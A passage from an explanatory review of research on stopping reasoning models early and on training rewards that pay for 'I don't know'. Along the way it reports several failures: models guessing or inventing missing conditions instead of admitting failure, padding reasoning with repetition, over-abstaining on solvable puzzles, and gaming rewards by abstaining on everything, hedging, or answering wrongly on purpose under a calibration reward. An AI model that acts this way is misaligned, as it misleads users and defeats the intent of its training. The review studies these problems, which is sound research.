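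They also prove that this approach can be better, by an arbitrarily large factor, than stopping based on how likely the current answer is to be correct. Suppose two chains each have a 1 percent chance of giving a correct answer now. One will find the solution with its next token, while the other will run for thousands of tokens and still be wrong. A threshold on the current answer's chance of being correct treats both chains the same, but the best policy continues the first and stops the second. The proof doesn't apply to Davidov and colleagues' rule, because that rule estimates whether the final answer will be correct and would give the two chains different values.

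In principle, OS-Pruner's reward also favours giving up. If a problem is hopeless, every extra token only adds to the penalty, so the best policy is to stop at once. But the system then makes the model answer anyway, so the user gets a quick wrong answer instead of being told that the model can't solve the problem.

OS-Pruner shortened chains by 20 to 60 percent on most tests, with little loss of accuracy. It cut the average length by only 7 percent for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the test most likely to include problems the model could not solve. The model failed 52 percent of its attempts there, so most failed attempts must have run nearly to the end. Ehab and colleagues explain that extra reasoning is more useful on hard problems. Their score for choosing between settings also penalised lost accuracy heavily, which favours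 settings that shorten chains less. They also removed chains that were unfinished at 15,000 tokens from the training data, and these probably included many hopeless attempts.

### Detecting flawed questions

Xie and colleagues wanted to stop a model's reasoning on flawed questions without interrupting it on sound ones. They compared reasoning chains from complete grade-school problems with chains from versions that lacked information, and collected 102 phrases typical of the incomplete versions, such as "impossible to determine". With these phrases collected, their method needs only the text of the chain and some examples of the model working on sound questions.

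One version measures how quickly the phrases accumulate. If the gaps between phrases in sound chains have mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and a new chain has *N* phrases in its first *t* tokens, the test statistic is

*Z* = (*N* − *t*/*μ*) / √(*tσ*²/*μ*³)

For instance, if the mean gap and its standard deviation are both 500 tokens, a sound chain should have about four phrases after 2,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of two. A chain with nine would have a *Z* of 2.5. The model stops when *Z* is so high that chance would be unlikely to produce it, even over repeated checks. This rule resembles Wald's tests but is only approximate, because phrases in a chain of thought don't occur independently.

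The other version divides the number of phrases by the number of tokens at each check to get a density. It records the highest density reached in the reasoning chain for each sound calibration question, then sets a threshold that few of these chains exceed. If new sound questions are statistically like the calibration questions, the developer can cap the chance of stopping one by mistake at a chosen level, such as 5 percent. The method does not guarantee how many flawed questions the rule will catch.

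On four collections of mathematics questions, both versions stopped the model on 47 to 75 percent of flawed questions and at most 5.5 percent of sound ones. This saved 38 to 70 percent of the tokens on flawed questions. On the two collections least like the calibration problems, a probe wrongly stopped two 14-billion-parameter models on 31 to 41 percent of sound questions, compared with at most 6 percent for the phrase rules.

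These rules seem to do little about problems that are merely too hard. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited ten stopping methods, including the phrase method, on standard benchmarks. The five models tested failed 18 to 40 percent of the mathematics and science questions when they reasoned in full, yet the phrase method saved few tokens and left accuracy about the same. A chain can fail without ever mentioning that something is missing, particularly when the problem contains everything needed to solve it.

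### Waiting for a settled answer

Many other methods try to stop a model once it has the answer. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example of a model that reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. They found such unnecessary steps in more than half of the correct responses they examined.

A well-known method of this type is DEER, which Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. When the model is about to write "Wait", DEER prompts it for a trial answer instead, then averages the probabilities the model assigned to that answer's tokens. If the average is above a threshold, typically about 0.95, the model stops reasoning and gives its conclusion. Otherwise, DEER discards the trial answer and the model continues. On four mathematics and science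 benchmarks, DEER shortened the reasoning chains of four DeepSeek models by 31 to 43 percent on average, while accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

The later audit by Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that DEER reduced accuracy in mathematics and science for all five models tested, for example from 82 to 77 percent for GPT-oss-20B. No method was consistently best. For most methods, the main cause of failure was stopping the model before it had a reliable answer. One possible reason is overconfidence. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be too confident in their trial answers.

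Other methods stop when the model gives the same trial answer several times in a row. Repetition can be misleading too, because the model has to answer even when it has reached no conclusion. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested this by asking for an answer twice from the same partial chain, with different wording. The answer changed 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of the chain and 16 percent of the time near the end. Early answers therefore depend heavily on how the question is worded, and using the same wording each time can make them look settled. DEER did better in these tests, losing as little as 0.3 points of accuracy for a saving of 28 percent.

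### When no correct answer is coming

A rule that stops the model once it is confident can fail when the model can't solve the problem. The model may never become confident, so the rule never stops it, or it may become confident in a wrong answer and stop to give that answer.

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) combined problems from AIME and a graduate-level science test, and labelled each by whether Qwen3-8B could solve it within the full token budget. When at least half of the problems were unsolvable for the model, a rule that stopped only on high confidence used close to the maximum number of tokens, because many reasoning chains never reached the confidence threshold.

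These rules also often stop a model on a wrong answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) checked where such rules would first have stopped five models on five benchmarks. At that point, the trial answer was wrong 44 percent of the time for a confidence rule like DEER's, and 64 percent of the time for a rule that waited for three identical answers. On AIME, these figures rose as high as 69 and 83 percent. Some of the chains with wrong trial answers would have gone on to a correct one, so the models could have solved some of these problems.

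The original DEER results show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 14-billion-parameter model stopped early on 27 and answered 18 correctly overall, so at least nine of the early stops gave a wrong answer. DEER still improved the model's score, from 15 correct answers to 18, but a user reading one of those wrong answers would have had no sign that the model had failed.

Stopping a model early occasionally produces a correct answer to a problem it seemed unable to solve. *LYNX* (2025) describes a mathematics problem on which a model reasoned in circles past 16,000 tokens without giving an answer. When a stopping rule interrupted it at 2,543 tokens instead, it answered correctly, so it could evidently solve the problem by then and had only failed to finish.

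A developer could also add a separate step that decides whether to show the user the answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) does this for models with a hard token limit, using the probabilities of the answer's tokens to control the overall rate of wrong submissions. This protects the user from some wrong answers but doesn't save tokens, because it judges completed answers.

Efficiency scores can hide how many tokens a method uses on problems it cannot solve. Nguyen and colleagues base their main efficiency score on the tokens a method uses for the questions it gets right, so a method that uses 30,000 tokens on a problem before failing gets the same score as one that fails after 300. They report total tokens separately.

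### Requiring progress

Wang and colleagues address the problem by adding a second threshold. As before, the model stops with an answer if its confidence is high enough. It now also stops if its confidence is too low for the number of tokens it has used. This lower threshold rises along an S-shaped curve:

minimum confidence = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*c*(*w* − *sB*)))

Here *w* is the number of tokens used and *B* is the full budget. The minimum rises from about *l* to about *u*, *c* sets how steeply it rises, and *s* sets how far through the budget it reaches the midpoint of the rise. A model can therefore start with low confidence but must become more confident to continue.

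With both thresholds, the model used fewer tokens for similar accuracy when at least half of the problems were unsolvable. It stopped reasoning at the upper threshold on most solvable problems and at the lower threshold on most unsolvable ones. When three quarters of the problems were solvable, the upper threshold alone provided most of the savings. The benefit of a rule for giving up therefore depends on how often users bring problems the model can't solve.

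To set the thresholds, the developer chooses an acceptable level of risk and supplies some questions with known answers. The method then corrects for the small number of questions and selects thresholds that should, with high probability, keep the true risk below that level. This assumes that the questions resemble those users will ask, and that the risk rises or falls steadily as the thresholds change. Wang and colleagues also set the two thresholds one after the other, which they acknowledge is less rigorous than setting them together.

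The guarantee for the lower threshold is weaker than it sounds, because the risk of giving up too soon is defined as the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have answered correctly. Suppose the rule stops a chain with 100 steps left, and only the last five would have given the correct answer. The loss is only 0.05, although the user has lost the whole solution. A model can therefore stay within a 5 percent risk limit and still give up on more than 5 percent of the problems it would have solved.

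The lower threshold also worked less well when the researchers set it using short chains and tested it on long ones. It requires a certain amount of progress by a certain number of tokens, so, like a fixed limit, it can stop a model that just needs more tokens.

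## Why usual training rewards guessing, and rewards that pay for "I don't know"

Most of the stopping rules described so far interrupt the model from outside without changing it. A developer could instead train the model to stop and write "I don't know" by itself. The usual training encourages guessing instead. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a probability *p* of being correct gets *p* on average, while an admission gets 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero. For example, a blind guess at a multiple-choice question with four options averages 0.25.

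This reward also gives the model no reason to stop early, because it has no penalty for using more tokens. In the earlier worked example, the model stopped only because each block carried a penalty. Without that penalty, the best policy is to reason for as long as the budget allows and then guess, which is roughly what many reasoning models do.

Most benchmarks use the same scoring. In the earlier example of ten questions, a leaderboard that counts correct answers would rank a model that answers all ten above one that gives up on four. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) made this argument and proposed that tests and training should penalise errors, give abstentions zero or partial credit, and state the scoring in advance.

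The usual training can also make a model worse at handling questions with missing information. Song, Shi and Zhao named this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). According to *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), they showed that models may invent the missing conditions and answer with high confidence. This fits the earlier result for Tülu 3, which got worse at abstaining after its last training stage. Liang and colleagues also trained one version of their small model without unanswerable questions. It got 67.5 percent of the answerable test questions right, ten points more than the version trained on both kinds, but it declined only 4.4 percent of the unanswerable ones, while the other version declined 68.1 percent.

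### What a model learns from a hopeless problem

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same question, say eight, and a program scores each one. The method then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

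If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The model learns nothing from the question, including that it should have stopped sooner. The same happens if the model admitted in one of the eight attempts that it could not solve the problem, because that also earned 0. Some developers filter out groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and sample new ones. This saves effort if the aim is to get better at solving problems, but it removes the problems from which a model could learn to give up.

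When a problem is nearly hopeless and only one attempt in eight is correct, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct attempt when half succeed. The program checks only the final answer, so if the one success was a lucky guess, training strongly reinforces guessing.

### Why wrong answers grow longer

GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that, as a side effect, longer wrong attempts get a weaker correction per token. If a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58, each token receives a penalty of 0.00058 when the attempt is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that when it is 10,000 tokens long. Among correct attempts, shorter ones get a stronger boost per token. Over many rounds, training therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

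Liu and colleagues checked five open-source programs for PPO, an older training method, and found the same division in all of them, so it predates GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every text fills a window of the same length.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both versions. Responses got longer in both cases as the rewards rose, but only with GRPO did they keep getting longer after the improvement had slowed. On five benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found similar evidence with a simpler training method. A model trained on both correct and incorrect attempts wrote longer responses than one trained only on correct attempts. Some of the length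 of failed reasoning may therefore come from a quirk of the training formula rather than the difficulty of the problems.

Other researchers lengthened wrong attempts on purpose. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that when they rewarded correct answers regardless of length, chains of thought grew until they exceeded the 16,000-token window and accuracy fell. They then rewarded correct answers more if they were short and penalized wrong answers less if they were long, so that the model would think longer when it was less likely to be right. They also added a separate penalty for exceeding the window. These changes made training more stable and improved benchmark scores.

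When the model can't solve a problem, however, the reward favours futile reasoning. Yeo and colleagues report that, with enough training, the model padded its reasoning on hard questions with repetition instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it tried fewer alternative approaches. They reduced the padding by penalising repeated phrases.

They also noticed that the chains became longer as the reward for a correct answer shrank relative to that for a wrong one. They call this "trained risk aversion". The model has to be more confident before it is worth ending its chain with an answer. Their model got no reward for abstaining, so it could only be more cautious by reasoning longer.

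Later practice is mixed. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model, was trained with the reward of Yeo and colleagues, and its responses gradually lengthened, which its developers took as a sign of more thorough reasoning. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested a reward for brevity and found that accuracy was higher and responses were shorter when only correct answers could earn it than when wrong answers could too.

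That finding shows how hard it is to shorten failed attempts with a length reward alone. If short wrong answers get a higher reward than long ones, the model benefits from guessing quickly. If only correct answers can get the bonus for brevity, the model gets no reward for ending a hopeless attempt early. Rewarding efficiency can still help with flawed questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that it raised four models' abstention rates on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 points. A more direct remedy is to reward "I don't know" more than a wrong answer.

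### A penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, proposed a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which changes one number in the usual reward. A correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer now earns −*λ*, where *λ* is a penalty that the developer chooses. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, then

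expected reward for answering = *p* − *λ*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *λ*)*p* − *λ*

This is above zero, and answering is therefore better than abstaining, when

*p* > *λ* / (1 + *λ*)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91 percent, and with 100 it is 99 percent. The usual reward has no penalty, so its threshold is zero. The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something.

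It is also equivalent to the rule of Davidov and colleagues, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns a fallback value *r*. Adding *λ* to each of the three rewards and dividing by 1 + *λ* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *λ* / (1 + *λ*) for an abstention. A fallback value of 0.3 therefore corresponds to a penalty of about 0.43. The developer can set the rewards by considering either how much harm a wrong answer does or how much an honest admission is worth.

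### Telling models about the penalty

Before changing the training, Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether a prompt would be enough. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, three sets of questions: 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, 1,273 medical exam questions and 448 graduate-level science questions. The prompt offered "I don't know" as a response. In four of the five conditions, they also included the scoring rules, with a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer, and instructed the model to maximise its expected reward.

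The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions. On the medical questions, no model abstained under any penalty, although between 6 and 36 percent of the answers were wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that is right 95 percent of the time loses 4.05 points per question on average if it answers everything, so it would do far better by never answering.

The science questions were an exception. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5 percent without a penalty to 21 percent with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 2 to 11 percent. These were also the hardest questions, with model accuracy ranging from 24 to 74 percent. So a higher penalty did make some models abstain more on difficult questions.

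Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override a habit of answering that the model acquired in training. Overconfidence could also explain part of the result, since a model that wrongly believes it is 99.9 percent likely to be right should answer even when the penalty is 100. But overconfidence doesn't explain every case. On a question about two people's salaries, DeepSeek V3 noticed that one of the pay rises was missing and reasoned that, with five points at stake, "I don't know" was the safest response, but it then submitted the wrong answer of 99,076.92.

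Examples may work better than a description of the scoring. Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them an unanswerable question, and the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-3B declined to answer rose from 9 to 59 percent. The same examples barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter version declined to answer. These questions were unanswerable because they contained a flaw, and a few examples may help less with problems that are merely too hard.

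### Training on logic puzzles

Mohamadi and colleagues tested the new reward on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver reads a statement from each of five, six or seven inhabitants and works out who is which. A third of the puzzles were hard, with statements such as "if Henry is a knave if and only if Victoria is a knave then ...". They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles using Dr. GRPO, once for each of six penalties from 0 to 20, and tested it on 10,000 others. The prompt always allowed the model to reply "I don't know".

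With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2 percent during training. These models abstained on roughly 5 to 15 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones, although nothing in a puzzle indicated its difficulty.

The penalty also reduced the number of correct answers. In a separate test, the model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5 percent of the puzzles right, abstained on 19.5 percent, and gave wrong or malformed responses to the other 3 percent. The model trained without a penalty got 84 percent right. The penalty therefore removed about 12 wrong answers per hundred puzzles, along with between six and seven correct ones.

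With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy puzzles jumped to 97 percent around step 80 of training, then fell to 10 percent by step 300. On the hard puzzles it stayed above 95 percent. Mohamadi and colleagues take the drop on easy puzzles as evidence that the model had kept its ability to solve puzzles and was learning when to use it. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

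Responses also became shorter, but this is weak evidence that the models had learned to recognise early which puzzles they could not solve. At the start of training, responses averaged more than 3,000 tokens, and 90 percent of those on hard puzzles reached the 4,096-token limit. Exceeding the limit brought the largest penalty, 1.5 times that for a wrong answer. The prompt also told the model to reply "I don't know" if it could not finish within 4,000 tokens. The penalty and the prompt both gave the model a reason to finish before the limit, but an "I don't know" received the same reward at token 3,900 as at token 100.

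### When a model abstains on everything

Abstaining on every puzzle earns 0. The version of this model trained with a penalty of 10 earned 0.56 per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20, so there was a much better policy that training did not find.

Che and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose the model answers with probability *a* and abstains otherwise. Training pushes on this probability in proportion to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no push back towards answering, even on questions where answering would earn a reward. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model and expect it to prevent extreme behaviour, but the same factor multiplies the penalty's push, so that nearly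 disappears too.

The process starts when answering everything loses points on average. Abstaining more often then raises the reward, and because the model's tendency to answer is partly shared between questions, it also abstains more on the ones it can answer. On the island puzzles, a model that is right 84 percent of the time and answers everything would average 0.04 points per puzzle with a penalty of 5, −0.76 with a penalty of 10, and −2.36 with a penalty of 20. These averages are consistent with the temporary spike at 10 and the permanent collapse at 20, but the calculation is only a rough guide because the model was less accurate early in training.

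Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse with trivia questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it could mostly answer correctly and questions it mostly could not, and tracked 500 that it could. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would try to answer these fell from 1 to less than 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right about 95 percent of the time. In a control run without rewards or penalties for the questions it could not answer correctly, it kept answering the others. A 7-billion-parameter version stopped answering just as fast and partly recovered after about 6,000 steps.

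A developer could easily miss such a collapse. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

*KARL* (2026) reports that even a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for abstaining, made models abstain too much early in training, and that they did not recover. Once every attempt in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more, just as when every attempt fails under the usual reward. Other projects have used the same rewards without this problem. Che and colleagues suggest that their training questions were easier for the model, so answering every question did not lose points.

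GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the penalty the developer chose for wrong answers. If one attempt in a group of eight is a wrong answer and the other seven are abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. A single correct answer among seven abstentions has an advantage of +2.65. So when answers are rare, the model learns to answer if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, whatever threshold the developer intended. Dr. GRPO, which Mohamadi and colleagues used, doesn't have this problem.

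### Rewarding an explanation

An admission is more useful if it tells the user what to do next. Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Abstain-R1, to decline unanswerable questions and name what was missing. In one example, the model has to find *x*² + *y*, but the question gives a condition only for *x*. A useful response says that *y* is not defined. Asking whether *x* is unique is also an abstention, but it directs the user to the wrong problem.

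They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek V3, then trained it with GRPO on a mix of about 70 percent answerable and 30 percent unanswerable questions. A second language model compared each explanation with a reference. The table lists their rewards alongside the others and omits the points for correct formatting.

| Reward scheme | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
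|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforced Hesitation | 1 | −*λ* | 0 |
| Abstain-R1, answerable question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Abstain-R1, unanswerable question | none exists | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with the right explanation |

On their main test, the model declined 68 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 9 percent, and gave the right explanation for 55 percent, up from less than 1 percent. The far larger DeepSeek R1 declined 52 percent and explained 47 percent correctly. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49 to 57 percent. The test came from the same collections as the fine-tuning examples, and the model made smaller gains of 9 and 10 points on two benchmarks it had not trained on.

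This scheme is unsuitable for out-of-reach problems. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and an admission scores −1, so a model that can't solve the problem scores higher by guessing. The researchers also need to know in advance which questions are unanswerable. They can know this for questions they have altered, but whether a problem is out of reach depends on the model. Reinforced Hesitation needs no such labels because it scores only the result, but it doesn't reward explaining the difficulty. It therefore doesn't train a model to distinguish "this question has no answer" from "I could not find the answer".

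### Giving up too often

Liang and colleagues penalised their model for saying "I don't know" to answerable questions because it otherwise declined too many of them. Without the penalty, it declined 82 percent of the unanswerable questions but also 36 percent of the answerable ones, and its accuracy fell to 46 percent. With the full penalty, it declined 20 percent of the answerable ones.

Mohamadi and colleagues measured over-abstention differently. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties on the two hardest levels of a competition mathematics collection. For each penalty, they took the problems on which the model usually abstained and checked how often the version trained without a penalty got them right.

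| Penalty *λ* | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No-penalty model's accuracy on the abandoned problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75.2% |

A penalty of 1 works well here, nearly halving the wrong answers while losing less than one correct answer per hundred problems. The model mostly abandons problems it would have got wrong. It would have solved only a third of them, compared with 88.5 percent of all problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 loses far more correct answers, 19 per hundred problems, to avoid between two and three wrong ones. That is still a gain if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a correct one is good, but otherwise most of those abstentions are mistakes.

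Some abstentions are mistakes under the model's own reward. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. But on one island puzzle that the no-penalty model solved 84 percent of the time, the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained in more than half of its attempts. On another puzzle, the model trained with a penalty of 10 followed the same reasoning as the no-penalty model, then stopped one step before the solution, citing the time it had spent and the complexity.

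The reasons a model gives for abstaining don't help to separate good abstentions from bad ones. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions and found that those that avoided an error read much the same as those that lost a solution. The model cited time or effort in 59 percent, as in "This is taking too long", and wrote that the puzzle was too hard in 23 percent. Only 14 percent described an impasse in the reasoning, such as a contradiction. The prompt had mentioned a token limit, which may have prompted many of the remarks about time.

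*TIAR* (2026) tries to reduce over-abstention by making the reward for an admission depend on how hard the problem is for the model. Its formula for the best abstention reward is 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. Unlike a fixed reward, this gives an admission 1 on a problem the model always fails (as much as for solving an easy problem), 0 on one it solves half the time, and −1 on one it always solves.

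### Ways to exploit the reward

A model can earn these rewards without becoming more honest. The simplest way is to abstain on everything. If the grader is a language model that gives credit for hedging, the model can also hedge, for example by adding that its answer may be wrong. Reinforced Hesitation avoids such hedging in its experiments by accepting only an exact answer or an exact "I don't know".

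Exact grading causes a different problem by rejecting correct answers whose notation differs from the reference. These made up between 10 and 21 percent of the mathematics answers that the program marked wrong. Such mistakes matter more as the penalty rises, so a very high penalty needs a nearly perfect grader. If a grader wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct answers and the penalty is 100, even a model that is always right scores slightly below zero on average by answering, since 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01.

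Rewards for accurate confidence can also encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the model always answers, states a probability *c* that it is right, and earns 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score is highest when the stated probability is accurate. But a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence earns 0.79 on average, while a model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence earns 1. Che and colleagues show that adding a large enough reward for correct answers removes this incentive.

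### Who chooses the penalty

Different users need different penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest about 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. The penalty should also be higher when answers take longer to check. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that changing the reward for abstention controls the balance between accuracy and made-up answers across several models and datasets. But the developer sets this reward once, during training, for everyone who uses the model.

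Mohamadi and colleagues tried to let users choose how cautious a model is by training a single model with varying penalties and stating the current one in the prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It did slightly worse than a model trained on the average penalty, as though the number in the prompt had little effect. For now, a developer who wants to offer several levels of caution has to train several models, and can also pass questions that one model abstains on to another.

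The alternative is to train the model to report its confidence and let each user set a threshold. Che and colleagues recommend this because a model that always answers in training can't learn to decline every question. In their trivia experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 98 percent of questions, with 94 percent accuracy. However, they used a probe to read the confidence from the model's activations and did not test whether the model could state it in words.

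Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the mathematics problems, and their method of training the model to abstain did better when the penalty for wrong answers was high. With a penalty of 1, the results were close. With a penalty of 10, the model that stated its confidence got 43 percent right and 2.6 percent wrong, while the model trained to abstain got 63 percent right and 2.8 percent wrong. The stated confidence was informative, but it was below the 91 percent threshold for many correct answers. Training abstention directly can therefore give better results if the training doesn't collapse, but training confidence is safer and more flexible.

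### Small models and large ones

All of these training experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the clearest results came from artificial puzzles. The results were less clear on mathematics, and the method's limits were most obvious on medical questions. Without a penalty for wrong answers, Qwen3-1.7B got half of the medical questions right. With a penalty of 5, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 87 percent, but it answered only 7 percent of them. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on more than 99 percent. Unlike the collapse on the island puzzles, this was close to the right policy, because the model could not reach the required 91 percent accuracy on any sizeable share of the questions.

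A stronger model would have more questions above the threshold, so it should lose fewer correct answers under the same penalty. In the trivia experiment, the larger model still collapsed, though it eventually recovered. Che and colleagues also point to a 2025 knowledge test that scored answers 1, 0 and −1, on which at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero. Those models would have done better by not answering at all, which is the condition under which a collapse can start. Whether it would start also depends on the training questions, which a developer can choose so that the model gets enough of them right.

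## Rewards that make the admission come early

A reward for "I don't know" encourages a model to admit failure, but not to do so early. Neither the reward in Reinforced Hesitation nor the fixed fallback value of Davidov and colleagues depends on when the model admits failure, so the model loses no reward by using its whole budget first.

### What a cost per token changes

The earlier worked example shows the effect of adding a penalty. The model can solve a problem with probability 0.6, and if it can, each block of 1,000 tokens produces the solution with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the budget is 32 blocks and the question has four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The table gives the best policy when no solution appears.

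| Reward for a wrong answer | Cost per block | Blocks before stopping | How the attempt ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | A guess |
| 0 | 0.02 | 11 | A guess |
| −1 | 0 | 32 | "I don't know" |
| −1 | 0.02 | 12 | "I don't know" |

The penalty for wrong answers determines whether the model ends by guessing or by admitting it cannot solve the problem, while the per-token length penalty determines how soon it stops. A developer who adds only a length penalty cuts 21 blocks of reasoning from each hopeless problem, but the user still gets a guess that is wrong three times in four. Raising the length penalty to 0.1 per block does more damage, because a model with no penalty for wrong answers then guesses without reasoning at all. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it would still reason for two blocks before giving up.

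The common length penalty described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) applies only to correct answers, so it does nothing to shorten a hopeless attempt. Penalizing every attempt for length does shorten hopeless ones, but GRPO magnifies the reward for a quick guess. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, and four lose 0.1 for length while the other four lose 0.3. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, −0.2, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.1, so each of the shorter wrong answers gets an advantage of +1, the same as a correct answer gets when half the attempts succeed.

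*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) makes a more general objection to fixed penalties. If Acc(*L*) is the accuracy at length *L* and *λ* is the penalty per token, training maximises

Acc(*L*) − *λL*

The best length is where one more token adds *λ* to accuracy. Accuracy is still rising at that point, so the model stops before accuracy peaks, which is appropriate if the compute saved matters. On a hopeless problem, accuracy stays at zero however long the model reasons, so the best length is zero. But the model often can't tell at the start whether a problem is hopeless. The proposed remedy is to reward length early in training and penalise it later. This should protect accuracy, but on hopeless problems the first phase rewards futile reasoning.

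### Rewarding reasoning by its value

Written out, the reward that De Sabbata and colleagues built from the value of computation is

log P(correct answer, given the question and chain) − log P(correct answer, given the question alone) − *γ* × tokens

where P is the model's own probability of producing the correct answer. They set *γ* to 0.1. Taken literally, this means that ten extra tokens are worth writing only if they multiply the probability of the correct answer by about 2.7.

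Training used 1,024 questions from each of four collections, covering school science, common sense, grade-school mathematics and logical deduction. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four chains per question, and the original model was fine-tuned on the chains that scored at or above that question's average. After training, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 171 tokens and scored 50.1 percent on a rescaled measure of accuracy. A version trained on correct chains of any length averaged 223 tokens and scored 47.4 percent.

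When a problem is too hard for the model, no reasoning chain raises the probability of the correct answer by much, so the shortest chain gets the highest reward. Because the model has no option to abstain, it learns to give a wrong answer sooner. De Sabbata and colleagues also note that a developer can discard every chain that leads to a wrong answer. A problem the model always fails then contributes nothing to training.

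### Penalising what follows the discovery

The SURE reward of Tsvilodub and colleagues does give credit for abstaining. It penalises reasoning that continues after the chain has identified missing information:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*

Accuracy is 1 if the model answers a sound question correctly or abstains on a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. *n* is the number of sentences in the chain, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose the model first mentions a missing distance in its tenth sentence. If it stops there and abstains, it earns a reward of 1. If it continues to 40 sentences before abstaining, it earns 0.625. If it uses those 40 sentences to invent a distance and calculate an answer, it earns 0.125.

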